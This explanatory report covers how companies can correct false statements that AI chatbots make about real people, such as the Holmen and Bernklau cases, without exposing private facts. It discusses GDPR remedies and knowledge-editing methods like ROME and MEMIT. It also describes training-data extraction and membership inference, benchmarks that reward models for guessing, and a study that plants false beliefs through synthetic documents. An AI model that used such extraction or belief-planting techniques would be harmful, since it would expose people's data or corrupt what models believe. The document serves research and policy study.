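# Correcting what AI models say about people without exposing their personal data

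## Why correcting a false statement about a person can expose them

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, generate text from statistical patterns in very large collections of writing. When a user asks about a real person, some of what the models generate is false. Correcting a false statement requires knowing at least that it is wrong and often what is true instead, and the true fact may be more private than the error.

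Anna Berg is an invented teacher. A user asks a chatbot why she left her post in 2019 and is told that she left after a fraud conviction. She has no conviction and actually left for cancer treatment, which few people know. The company that runs the chatbot has three ways to correct the answer.

Substitution replaces the false statement with the true one. The chatbot now answers that Anna Berg left for cancer treatment, which removes the accusation but reveals her diagnosis to every employer who asks.

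If the correction is a denial, the chatbot says only that she has no fraud conviction. This keeps her illness private, but it links her name to fraud for readers who had never heard the accusation and makes them wonder why she left.

Withdrawal means that the chatbot doesn't answer questions on the point, or doesn't answer any questions about her. It then discloses nothing directly, but if it answers freely about her former colleagues, its refusal to discuss her reveals that something happened. Refusing all questions about her also withholds true and useful information, such as her years of teaching.

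A false statement about a person is still information about her. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats an allegation as personal data even if no source contains it, and holds the operator responsible for its accuracy. *Data Protection and Large Language Models*, a training text on an EU site, explains that this is because the legal definition depends on whether information relates to an identifiable person, and accuracy is considered only after that.

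### Where the false statements come from

A model's answers depend on its weights, which are numbers that developers set by training. A large model has billions of them. In pretraining, the model predicts each next piece of a text, and a procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual continuation more probable. In post-training, developers adjust the same weights further, largely by rewarding good answers. The trained model contains no entry for Anna Berg that an engineer could open and correct.

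*Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research* (Magnussen and Böhme, 2026) lists several causes of false statements about people, and at least three could have produced the answer about Anna Berg. The training text may be wrong or out of date. For example, a local news site may have reported a charge that prosecutors later dropped. The model may also have confused her with another Anna Berg who did commit fraud. Or it may have had no source and generated a plausible reason for a sudden departure. The user sees the same sentence in each case. Many chatbots also search the web before they answer, so the error may come from a page the system has just fetched.

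The cause of the error affects how to correct it. If the conviction belongs to someone else with the same name, the company could clear the teacher by having the chatbot explain that a different Anna Berg was convicted, but this would reveal that person's criminal record to everyone who asks.

The fullest account of invention, which the field calls hallucination, comes from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked an open model, DeepSeek-V3, for Adam Kalai's birthday, and asked for it only if known. Three attempts produced three different dates, all wrong. (Their own correction is a discreet one: the paper places the true date in autumn and leaves it at that.)

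Their explanation goes by way of an easier task, sorting statements into valid and invalid. Any model that generates text can also sort, if one counts as valid every statement to which it assigns more than a certain probability. A model that sorts badly must therefore generate errors too, and Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound:

error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures how miscalibrated the model's probabilities are, which is small after pretraining. For birthdays |V|/|E| is also small, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Because birthdays follow no pattern, a model cannot tell right dates from wrong ones for people whose birthdays were not in its training text. A model fresh from pretraining should therefore err on at least the share of such facts that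 appear exactly once in that text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, it should get at least 20% of them wrong. The reason a private person left a job is a similar fact, because nothing predicts it and written sources mention it once or never.

Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training, which should fix this by teaching models to decline, often fails to, because most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Models therefore score higher by guessing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports results for two of the company's older models on a set of short factual questions. One gave no specific answer to 52% of them and got 26% wrong. The other declined 1% and got 75% wrong, although its share of right answers was slightly higher, at 24% against 22%.

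Models have improved a good deal since. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a benchmark of factual recall, wrong answers made up 4% of the responses that were not correct for the best model on this measure, Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in conversations users had flagged, the model made substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor and repeated fewer of the flagged errors. Neither test is about private individuals. Declining more often also helps mainly against invented claims. If the training text contains a false charge against someone, or a true one against a namesake, the model can draw on it and has less reason to decline.

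Models are more likely to fabricate claims about subjects that are rare in their training text, which *PhantomBench* (2026) describes as well established, so obscure people are worse off than famous ones. Staufer (2025) notes in *What Should LLMs Forget?* that models may also invent attributes when little context tells one person from another. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found that, on questions about scientists, errors were less frequent when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, falling from 13.52% to 8.20% in one GPT setting. This suggests that better-known people do not simply crowd out lesser-known ones. The models were misled by a learned link between a person and an institution, award or role that was strong enough to override what the question specified.

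### Eight kinds of error

Such a link harmed Martin Bernklau, a German journalist who reports on court cases. In August 2024 Microsoft's Bing Copilot described him as a confessed child abuser and a swindler of widows, and gave his phone number and home address in the same output. He had covered those crimes as a reporter. Microsoft responded with a filter that blocked his name entirely, which is the widest form of withdrawal. Magnussen and Böhme point out that such a block may prevent readers and possible employers from finding a journalist's work.

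They sort errors of this kind under eight headings, and a single statement can fall under several.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | The model invents the claim, sometimes with references | A harassment accusation, complete with newspaper citation, against a man with no link to any such case |
| Role | The event is real, but the person's part in it is wrong | A whistleblower in a bribery scandal becomes a convicted offender |
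| Relation | Two parties do have a connection, but a different one | The winner of an organisation's award becomes its treasurer |
| Identity | The model confuses people with the same or a similar name | Felix Grundy and Joseph R. Grundy, US senators a century apart, become one man |
| Time | Dates shift, or old information passes for current | Nicola Sturgeon is still Scotland's first minister in December 2024, nearly two years after resigning |
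| Location | The place is wrong | A resident of Cambridge, Massachusetts, lives in the United Kingdom |
| Context | The words are real, but the setting is wrong | A line from a Bob Marley song becomes a remark in an interview |
| Inference | The model draws an unfounded conclusion about the person | A woman becomes a mother |

Magnussen and Böhme consider errors of fact, errors of location and outdated information fairly easy to handle, since removing the bad information mostly fixes them. Other kinds of error need more than removal. Bernklau's name belongs with those trials, so an engineer who cut the link between them would delete accurate information about his career along with the slander. Anna Berg's case is an error of fact if the conviction was invented, and an error of identity if it belongs to someone else with her name.

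Privacy researchers have mostly overlooked the accuracy of personal data. Magnussen and Böhme reviewed several widely cited surveys of privacy in language models and found that none mentions it. The surveys deal with leaks and attacks. One discusses the right to be forgotten under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, but not the accuracy principle in the same law. Correcting a false statement about a person involves both privacy and accuracy, because the correction requires handling more personal data.

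### What a model keeps from its training

A model has memorized training text when it retains the text closely enough to reproduce it. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveys what encourages this. Larger models memorize more, and repetition in the training text greatly increases memorization. In one experiment, models trained on text containing duplicates produced ten times as much memorized text as models trained on the same text with the duplicates removed. Models also tend to retain text from late in training and lose text from early in training.

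Extraction is getting such text, or other stored data, out of a system. The simplest method is to supply the beginning of a passage and see whether the model completes it. Membership inference tries to establish only whether a given record was in the data, usually by using the fact that models assign higher probability to text they have trained on. Even this can harm someone, because confirming that a person's record is in a cancer ward's patient list reveals their illness.

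How much personal data models memorize is disputed. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three older open models in 32 languages. The largest completed about 1% of email addresses and 0.2% of phone numbers when given the text that had preceded them in training. Most of these completions could be explained without memorization. For example, an email address might consist of the person's name, or a phone number might differ by one digit from a fax number in the prompt. When Luo and colleagues excluded prompts that gave away the answer, the models recovered almost nothing, and membership inference did little better than chance. The International Center for Law & Economics (2026), a think tank, adds that a false statement about someone does not prove that a model stores data about them.

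Both points are fair, but they concern text that a model saw incidentally during training. A true fact that engineers train into the weights as a correction is different, because they add it last and keep training until the model reproduces it in response to the person's name.

For most people, the model had no such fact to begin with. In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026), 303 EU residents checked what GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, associated with their names. It did well on traits that a name or simple statistics can suggest, such as sex or gender (94% right) and native language (77%). It got the occupation right for 2 of the 30 people who asked about it, the date of birth for 2 of 44, and a medical condition for none of 9. Nine people is a very small sample, and newer models may do better. But the pattern fits the theory, and it suggests that a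 substitution in Anna Berg's case would probably supply a fact the model never had, rather than restore one it had garbled. In a separate survey by Staufer and Morehouse, a medical condition ranked third among 50 items that respondents would worry about a model knowing or fabricating, behind phone number and residence. Of those who checked their names, 72% wanted models to erase or correct what they generate about them.

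### Five places where a correction can leak

The answer on the screen is only one of the places where Anna Berg's correction might give her away.

- The request. To complain, she has to tell the company who she is and which statement is wrong, and she may attach a hospital letter as proof.
- The stored record of the request. The company keeps her complaint on file, or adds her to a list of corrections that the chatbot consults, and an employee or an intruder may read it.
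- The changed weights. If engineers have written the true reason into the model, anyone with a copy of the weights, or with enough patience for questions, can try to extract it.
- The answers. A substitution discloses the diagnosis to whoever asks, and a denial discloses that there was an accusation.
- The comparison of an old version with a new one. Someone who kept last year's model can put the same questions about a few thousand teachers to both versions and see whose answers changed. Even if the new answer contains nothing private, the change suggests that she complained.

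Substitution risks exposing her diagnosis in all five cases. Denial and withdrawal don't require disclosing it in any of them, unless the company demands proof of why she really left. But they can still single her out as someone with something to correct.

Any method of correction should be judged by whether it fixes the error and by what it newly reveals about the person who complained and about others, such as the namesake with the real conviction. To fix the error, the method has to keep the fraud conviction out of the chatbot's answers even when a user words the question differently or asks about dishonest teachers without naming anyone. What the method newly reveals depends on what an outsider could have learned before. If Anna Berg had written a newspaper column about her illness, a substitution would reveal little more. Since she kept it to herself, the correction should be compared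 with a chatbot that was wrong about her and very likely had no diagnosis to reveal.

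## What the law asks for: correct the statement or stop making it

The GDPR gives Anna Berg a right to have the chatbot's false claim of a fraud conviction corrected, but it doesn't specify what the chatbot should tell people afterwards. Its rules suit a database, where a clerk can find a wrong entry and change it. Four provisions matter most.

The accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) requires the controller, here the company that runs the chatbot, to take every reasonable step to erase or rectify inaccurate personal data without delay, whether or not anyone complains. Because either remedy is enough, the company could comply by having the chatbot replace the inaccurate statement with a correct one, deny it, or stop making it.

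Accuracy also depends on the purpose of the processing, which companies and regulators see differently. Canadian law has a similar clause, and OpenAI told regulators there that it uses personal information to build models that produce relevant text by predicting the next word. Judged by that purpose, a plausible but made-up criminal conviction would hardly count as an error. In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), the regulators looked instead at what OpenAI lets people do with ChatGPT. They point out that users may ask for someone's biography, and that a false answer can damage that person's reputation.

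Article 16 gives people the right to rectification. Substitution is the obvious way to satisfy it. A denial arguably satisfies it too, since "Anna Berg has no fraud conviction" is an accurate statement on the same point, and the Article also lets people complete a record with a supplementary statement. The main dispute is whether a withdrawal can satisfy Article 16.

Article 17, on erasure, applies only in listed cases, such as when a company has processed the data unlawfully. It can support a withdrawal but not a denial, which keeps her name next to the allegation. It also has an exception for freedom of expression and information.

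Under Article 18, someone who contests the accuracy of their personal data can have the company restrict its use of the data while it checks them. The company may still store the data but generally may not use them, which amounts to a temporary withdrawal.

| Provision | Substitution | Denial | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(d), accuracy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Article 16, rectification | Yes | Arguably | Disputed |
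| Article 17, erasure | No | No | Yes, in the listed cases |
| Article 18, restriction | No | No | Yes, for a time |

### noyb's two complaints

noyb is a campaign group in Vienna, founded by the privacy activist Max Schrems. It holds that a company that cannot make a system's statements about people accurate may not use the system to generate such statements. Errors may be tolerable in a student's homework, on this view, but not in information about individuals. The group set out its position in noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), which announced a complaint to the Austrian data protection authority.

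The complaint was about ChatGPT repeatedly giving a wrong date of birth for an unnamed public figure. Schrems confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was that person. He asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date, and OpenAI replied that it could not. According to noyb, the company also failed to tell him what data it held about him and where the data came from.

noyb objected that ChatGPT kept guessing instead of telling users that it lacked the information. A withdrawal on that single point would apparently have met the objection. The group did not publish the right date when it announced the complaint, so its own public correction was a denial.

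The other complaint is about a far worse statement. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record and no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to murder the third, and had been sentenced to 21 years. ChatGPT invented the crimes, but it got his home town and the number of his sons right, and the age gap between the boys nearly right. noyb's *Complaint* (2025), filed with the Norwegian authority, lists these matches and so confirms to every reader which parts of the answer were true, although noyb blacked out the actual age difference.

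OpenAI had sent Holmen a standard reply. noyb asked the authority to order the company to delete the answer and fine-tune the model, which means training it further, until it gives accurate results about him. This goes well beyond requiring OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from guessing. noyb also asked for a limit on the processing of his data during the investigation and suggested a fine. A noyb lawyer, quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, argued that people have a right to have false data "changed to reflect the truth", and that a small disclaimer is not enough.

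ChatGPT no longer calls Holmen a murderer. noyb attributes this to the chatbot's web search, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. But most online material about Holmen is now probably coverage of his complaint. An answer based on that coverage clears him of the murders, but people who had never heard of him also learn from it that a chatbot accused him of them.

Neither complaint has produced a decision. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, a log of the birthday case, shows that the Austrian authority attempted conciliation in May 2024 and concluded that September that it could not decide the case alone. In January 2025 the complaint reached a complaint-handling unit at Ireland's Data Protection Commission. noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* page still listed it as pending in late October 2026.

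noyb tried to keep Holmen's case out of Ireland by naming OpenAI's American company and arguing that the Dublin office mostly does sales. The attempt failed. The Irish commission is now handling the complaint, as Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, noted in October 2026. In late November noyb still listed it as pending, with no new entry since June 2025. Jansen also raises a question that the commission may have to answer first, which is whether every invented statement about an identifiable person is personal data. The proposed test is whether the statement appears factual or fictional. Holmen's answer read like a summary of news reports, so it would very likely count.

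The Irish commission may never rule on either case, because it can close complaints by agreement. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes one complaint closed this way. A person in the Netherlands had asked OpenAI for all the personal data it had used to train its models. OpenAI replied that its training data are not indexed by person. It could search for a verified email address, but found no trace of this person's. It also promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training. The complainant wrote in October 2024 that they were still dissatisfied, but did not respond when the commission later asked whether they accepted the outcome. The commission treated the complaint as withdrawn.

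Elsewhere in Europe there is little guidance. A task force of the EU's data protection authorities concluded in 2024 that OpenAI's warnings to users help prevent misunderstanding but do not satisfy the accuracy principle, as ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance* reports. Italy's authority fined OpenAI €15 million and found that it had breached many provisions, including the accuracy principle, according to Chiara (2025). A court in Rome annulled the decision in March 2026. It had been the only final GDPR decision in Europe on the period when companies launched generative AI, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The court had not yet published its reasons, so it was unclear whether it had rejected the findings or only the size of the fine.

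### OpenAI's answer to the birthday complaint

OpenAI told Schrems that it could keep the wrong date from appearing only by blocking all information about him, according to noyb's account, which Christakis (2024) quotes in *AI Hallucinations and Data Subject Rights under the GDPR*. OpenAI argued that because he is a public figure, such a block would violate its own freedom to inform and the public's right to be informed.

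Freedom of expression does not protect the wrong date. In *TU and RE v Google*, a 2022 case about search results, the EU's Court of Justice held that the right to inform does not cover content if a more than minor part of it is inaccurate. But a block on Schrems's name would also remove everything else about him, and OpenAI had a point in defending that material. He has brought some of Europe's best-known privacy cases, and people have good reason to read about them.

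The weakness was the claim that nothing narrower was possible. But OpenAI has since told the Canadian regulators that it can now block a single detail about a public figure while letting ChatGPT give accurate information about the rest. In a 2024 article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Christakis had expected filters of this kind. If OpenAI's description is right, it could now stop ChatGPT from giving a birthday for Schrems without blocking information about his court cases.

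For other people, the procedure is more involved. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, OpenAI checks whether the model produces the disputed statement and whether it is wrong, and may then try to fine-tune the model. If that doesn't work, OpenAI adds verified personal data, such as the person's name, to a blocklist, and ChatGPT stops answering questions about that person. OpenAI has more recently added a milder option, where a correction request can make ChatGPT search the web whenever someone asks about the person. OpenAI maintains that this addresses the risk of inaccurate answers.

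It should help people when the web is accurate about them, but it could harm Anna Berg. If a local news site still carries the report of a charge that prosecutors dropped, a search will find that report, and no page will explain why she left.

Christakis objects that noyb's strict reading is disproportionate. In the IAPP article, he argues that demanding complete accuracy, or fining a company because its chatbot guessed a celebrity's birthday wrong, would impose a heavy burden without preventing any harm. He prefers the approach of the UK's data protection regulator, which ties the required accuracy to the use. A creative writing tool can freely produce invented details, while one that people consult for facts needs stricter standards and clear warnings. This is a fair reply to the birthday complaint but a poor one to Holmen's, where the statement was serious and the user had asked a plain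 factual question.

### Martin Bernklau and the dispute over blocking

Bernklau, the court reporter whom Microsoft's Copilot described as a child abuser, did not get a correction. He filed a criminal complaint for slander, but prosecutors rejected it because no real person was the author of the claims. Microsoft promised the Bavarian data protection authority that it would delete the false content, but Bernklau said the deletion lasted only three days, as Futurism reports. After that, Copilot appeared to block his name completely, though he said its behaviour had been changing daily, even hourly, for three months.

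The harm that Magnussen and Böhme expect from such a block is plausible, although they do not document any loss. Ibrahim (2026), in *AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes*, describes the journalist as retired, so lost readers probably matter more to him than lost commissions. When he asked Microsoft to stop its chatbot from calling him a criminal, the company stopped it from mentioning him at all, so he also lost any say in how it presented him.

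Microsoft arguably rectified the data by blocking the false statement, because Article 5(1)(d) names erasure and rectification side by side and the block stops users from reading the statement. A practical argument for accepting blocking is that OpenAI may be unable to guarantee that a corrected error will never return. The Canadian regulators accepted this and said blocking may be "the only viable alternative to correction". But calling it an alternative implies that it is not itself correction, and the regulators were not applying the GDPR. They still found that OpenAI's handling of its older models had breached the right to correction, largely because the company neither corrected nor blocked information when it could not verify that it was about the person asking. The federal commissioner now considers the matter conditionally resolved because of the newer measures.

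The structure of the GDPR, however, suggests that a block does not satisfy Article 16. Rectification and erasure have separate Articles, and if a block were enough, a company could answer every request for correction by deleting the person's data. Article 18 also lets people whose data a company has processed unlawfully refuse erasure and ask for restriction instead, a choice that would mean little if the company could make it for them.

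noyb has a further objection, which is that a company that hides a false statement from users may still be processing it internally. This matters most where the statement comes from the training text. If the model invented the conviction on the spot, there may be no stored falsehood behind the filter, only a tendency to guess.

Whether a block is an adequate remedy also depends heavily on how wide it is. If ChatGPT declines to give a birthday for Schrems but answers everything else, he loses almost nothing, and insisting on the true date would be pedantic. Bernklau lost his whole public record, but a narrower block would have been hard to design because his own reporting ties his name to those crimes. For Anna Berg, the company could block only the reasons for her departure. Users could still learn about her years of teaching and her privacy would be protected, though they might wonder why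 that one question gets no answer. It seems reasonable to treat this narrow block as an adequate remedy if she agrees to it, and a block on her whole name as erasure she did not ask for.

### Whether the rights reach the model itself

In asking OpenAI to fine-tune its model, noyb assumes that the law applies to the model's weights as well as to what the chatbot tells people. The Hamburg data protection authority disputes this. It argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that language models contain no personal data. Denmark's data protection authority had taken a similar position earlier.

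In Christakis's account of Hamburg's argument, training breaks text into tokens, which are numbers that stand for words or parts of words, and turns them into mathematical relations. The text loses its references to particular people, leaving only general patterns from which the model composes each answer afresh. Researchers can sometimes extract personal data, but Hamburg gives this little weight. On its reading of EU case law, only lawful means that don't take disproportionate effort count towards identifying someone, and a successful attack usually takes skill and time that ordinary users lack. Hamburg therefore concludes that storing a model is not processing personal data, and that nobody can demand the rectification of weights. The company must still answer requests for access, rectification or erasure that concern the system's inputs or outputs.

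Critics reply that if a chatbot reliably gives Donald Trump's date of birth, the date must be in the model in some form. The lawyers Lokke Moerel and Marijn Storm feared that Hamburg's view would leave people without recourse against inaccurate answers. Christakis thinks this misreads Hamburg, which expressly says that people's rights apply to the answers.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, declined to adopt Hamburg's general rule. Its Opinion 28/2024, from December 2024, concludes that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous and that authorities must examine each model individually. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from it, and an insignificant likelihood that queries could produce such data, intentionally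 or not. Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model that fails either condition contains personal data, and people's rights can then extend to its weights.

The evidence on memorization partly supports both sides. Luo and colleagues found very low extraction rates for email addresses and phone numbers, which fits Hamburg's view, while text that recurs often in the training data fits the critics' view better. If the model made up Anna Berg's conviction, the correction should focus on the model's answers on either view, because the Board's tests apply to data from the training set and an invented crime was never in it. If the model learned the charge from a news report, the two views lead to different conclusions.

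They would also apply differently to a substitution written into the weights. Hamburg's reasoning holds only if training has dissolved the individual facts. If engineers train a model until it links Anna Berg's name to cancer treatment, they have deliberately put a personal fact in the weights, and anyone can retrieve it with an ordinary question. That model seems unlikely to pass the Board's test.

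France's regulator, the CNIL, focuses more on what a company can reasonably do. Under its 2025 guidance, retraining is a proper response to a request that concerns the model, provided the company still has the training data and the cost is not disproportionate. A company can retrain periodically to handle several requests at once. Where retraining would be disproportionate, the CNIL accepts filters on the answers if the company can show they are effective and robust. It prefers general rules against producing personal data to a list of the people who have complained, which would itself be a revealing collection of personal data.

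The CNIL's position seems the most workable of these, but it leaves the company to judge what is disproportionate, at least until a regulator checks. Ruschemeier (2025) argues in *Generative AI and data protection* that people have rights to rectification and erasure in law but cannot enforce them against these models in practice. One reason is that deleting a record from the training data does not remove what a trained model has already learned from it. She also doubts that a company can plead impossibility if it knew before building the model that it could not meet such requests.

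### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. They would not change the accuracy principle or the rights to rectification, erasure and restriction, but three of the proposed changes could affect corrections indirectly.

The most relevant proposed change is a new exemption for small amounts of sensitive data, such as health information, that remain in AI systems despite efforts to keep them out. A company that found such data in a model would have to remove it. If removal took disproportionate effort, the law would expressly accept blocking as a fallback, requiring the company to keep the data from affecting the answers or reaching third parties. The exemption would be an awkward basis for deliberately training Anna Berg's diagnosis into a model, because it depends on the company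 trying to keep such data out. It would not cover the false conviction, because the GDPR deals with criminal records in a separate Article.

The proposal would also give people an unconditional right to object when a company relies on its legitimate interests to process their data for AI, which could make a withdrawal easier to obtain. It would narrow the definition of personal data too, so that information is not personal for an organisation that has no reasonable means of identifying the person. This might help a company that argues, as Hamburg does, that its model's weights contain no personal data, but it would make little difference to an answer that gives someone's full name.

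### Defamation suits in the United States

Americans have no general equivalent of Article 16, and some have sued for defamation instead. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. It found that the journalist had not believed the claim, that ChatGPT carried warnings about errors, and that Walters had not shown that the company was at fault or that he had suffered any loss. Meta settled a similar suit by the activist Robby Starbuck in August 2025. Even a successful suit mainly yields money, because American courts are reluctant to order anyone to retract a statement or to forbid future ones. Defamation law can still encourage a correction, since many states limit damages if the plaintiff did not first ask for a retraction. Someone like Anna Berg would be more exposed than under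 the GDPR, because she would have to contest the fraud claim in public court records, and the company's lawyers could demand documents showing why she really left.

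## The case for writing the true fact into the model

Knowledge editing would have suited Martin Bernklau, the court reporter whom Copilot described as the criminal in trials he had covered. If Microsoft's engineers could have changed that one fact in the model's weights, Copilot would have identified him as the journalist who covered them. The edit would have preserved his public record and exposed nothing private, because his reporting was already public.

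An edit changes only a small part of the weights, so the company doesn't have to retrain the model for each complaint. Editing is also quick. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) reports that 10,000 edits with MEMIT, a method explained below, took about 9 hours on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, and 3.6 hours on a LLaMA model running at lower numerical precision. That is between one and four seconds per fact.

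Editing the model's weights makes the model itself answer correctly, without having to look anything up. Filters and retrieval overrides change what users see but leave the error in the model, so anyone who runs the model without them gets the old falsehood.

Writing the true fact into the model is also close to the further training that noyb requested for Arve Hjalmar Holmen. It would make filters harder to justify under the CNIL's guidance, because a company that can correct a fact in seconds could hardly claim that the correction takes disproportionate effort.

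The argument for writing the true fact into the model is strongest when that fact is public or harmless, as with Bernklau. For Anna Berg, the same technique would store her diagnosis in the model's weights.

### How a middle layer stores a fact

A language model represents each token of a text as a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token to another, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each token's numbers separately.

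Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where a model retrieves a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL, an early open model, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded all the model's internal numbers as it completed each prompt. Then they added random noise to the numbers for the subject's name, which usually spoiled the answer. In each further run, they kept the noise but restored the recorded numbers at one token in one layer, and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered.

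Across 1,000 facts, the noise cut the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one middle layer at the last token of the subject's name brought back 8.7 points. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward parts of the middle layers.

Meng and colleagues therefore treat such a part as a store of keys and values. The key is the model's internal representation of the subject, such as Anna Berg. The value is another list of numbers, from which later layers work out what to say about her. A matrix of weights, W, connects the two, and the model looks up the value by multiplying:

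value = W × key

Engineers can change what the model says about Anna Berg by leaving her key as it is and changing W so that the key maps to a different value.

### One edit, step by step

Meng and colleagues built a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) on this idea. It takes a fact as a subject (Anna Berg), a relation (left her post because of) and an object (cancer treatment).

1. Engineers find the key. They run the model on her name with various short random texts in front of it, read off the numbers that enter W at the last token of the name, and average them.
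2. They search for a new value that makes "cancer treatment" the likely continuation of "Anna Berg left her post because of". The search also penalises values that change how the model continues "Anna Berg is a", so that the rest of its description of her stays much the same. No weights change at this stage.
3. They add a matrix ΔW to W, so that her key now leads to the new value.

In the notation of Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, the matrix is

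ΔW = r kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

- k is the key, written as a column of numbers, and kᵀ is the same key written as a row.
- r is the new value minus the old value, Wk.
- C summarises the other keys that the edit should disturb as little as possible. Engineers take a large sample of keys from Wikipedia text, multiply each key by its own transpose to get a matrix, and add up the matrices. C⁻¹ is the inverse of C.
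- The expression below the line is a single number, which scales the result.

Multiplying ΔW by k cancels that number and leaves r, so the edited weights turn k into Wk + r, which is exactly the new value. Many other matrices would also do this, but using C picks out the one that changes the values of the Wikipedia keys least overall.

In a toy example with two numbers per list, W and C are both the identity matrix, which leaves any list it multiplies unchanged. Anna Berg's key is k = (0.6, 0.8), so her old value is also (0.6, 0.8), which later layers turn into "a fraud conviction". The value that leads to "cancer treatment" is (1.6, −0.2).

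- The difference is r = (1.6 − 0.6, −0.2 − 0.8) = (1, −1).
- The number below the line is 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, so ΔW is simply r times kᵀ. Its rows are (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8).
- Adding the identity matrix gives new weights with rows (1.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.2).
- The new weights turn her key into 1.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.6 and −0.6 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = −0.2, which is the new value.

With the same weights, the edit also changes the values of other people whose keys overlap with Anna Berg's. A colleague with the key (0.8, −0.6), which is at a right angle to hers, keeps exactly the same value. Another colleague, with the key (1, 0), goes from the value (1, 0) to (1.6, −0.6). That is 60% of the change made for Anna Berg, because the two keys overlap by 0.6. Another person named Anna Berg would probably get nearly all of the change, because ROME takes the key from the name, and Sun and colleagues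 found that different sentences containing the same name produce very similar keys.

A ROME edit also works in only one direction. Meng and colleagues explain that the model stores "the Space Needle is in Seattle" separately from "the landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. After the edit, the chatbot could give the right reason for Anna Berg's departure and still name her when someone asks which local teacher committed fraud. The same limit also protects her a little, because a question about teachers who have had cancer wouldn't necessarily bring up her name.

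### Many edits, and protection for everything else

ROME handles one fact at a time, which is too slow and too damaging for a company with thousands of requests. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, makes many edits in one calculation:

ΔW = R Kᵀ(C + K Kᵀ)⁻¹

K holds the keys of all the subjects side by side, and R holds the differences between their new and old values. C has the same role as before, with an added weight that sets how strongly to protect existing facts. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, six of them in GPT-J, so that no single layer has to change much.

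The drawback is that individual edits are no longer exact. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME requires the new value to come out exactly, while MEMIT minimises the total error over new and old facts. In the toy case, with C still the identity, MEMIT would move Anna Berg's value only halfway, to (1.1, 0.3). A lower weight on C would bring it closer to the target but protect other people less.

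The compromise worked well with real models. After Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues wrote 10,000 facts into GPT-J, the model gave the new answer 96.7% of the time, and 89.7% of the time when they reworded the question. With ROME applied 10,000 times in a row, the model gave the new answer only 21.0% of the time.

AlphaEdit, from Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tries to avoid the compromise. It restricts each edit to directions that the protected keys don't use:

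ΔW = R KᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K KᵀP + I)⁻¹

Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits, which the method also tries to preserve, and I is the identity matrix. P is a projection matrix that removes any part of the update that would act on a protected key, so multiplying the update by a protected key gives zero. Engineers typically estimate the protected keys from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia. They calculate P once and reuse it for every later edit.

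In the toy case, if C is the identity, the protected keys cover both available directions, so P is zero and AlphaEdit can't change anything. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) points out that the protected keys usually cover every direction in real models too. AlphaEdit gets around this by treating the least used directions as empty, so each edit disturbs the protected facts slightly, and the disturbance builds up. The paper's method, also called BetaEdit, penalises this disturbance and periodically recalculates P so that it also covers earlier edits.

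### Fine-tuning on thousands of synthetic documents

Engineers can also write a fact into a model by training it on documents that state the fact. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this with 24 false claims of varying plausibility, such as the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true. A language model then proposed types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, generated ideas for each type, and wrote and revised the documents. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

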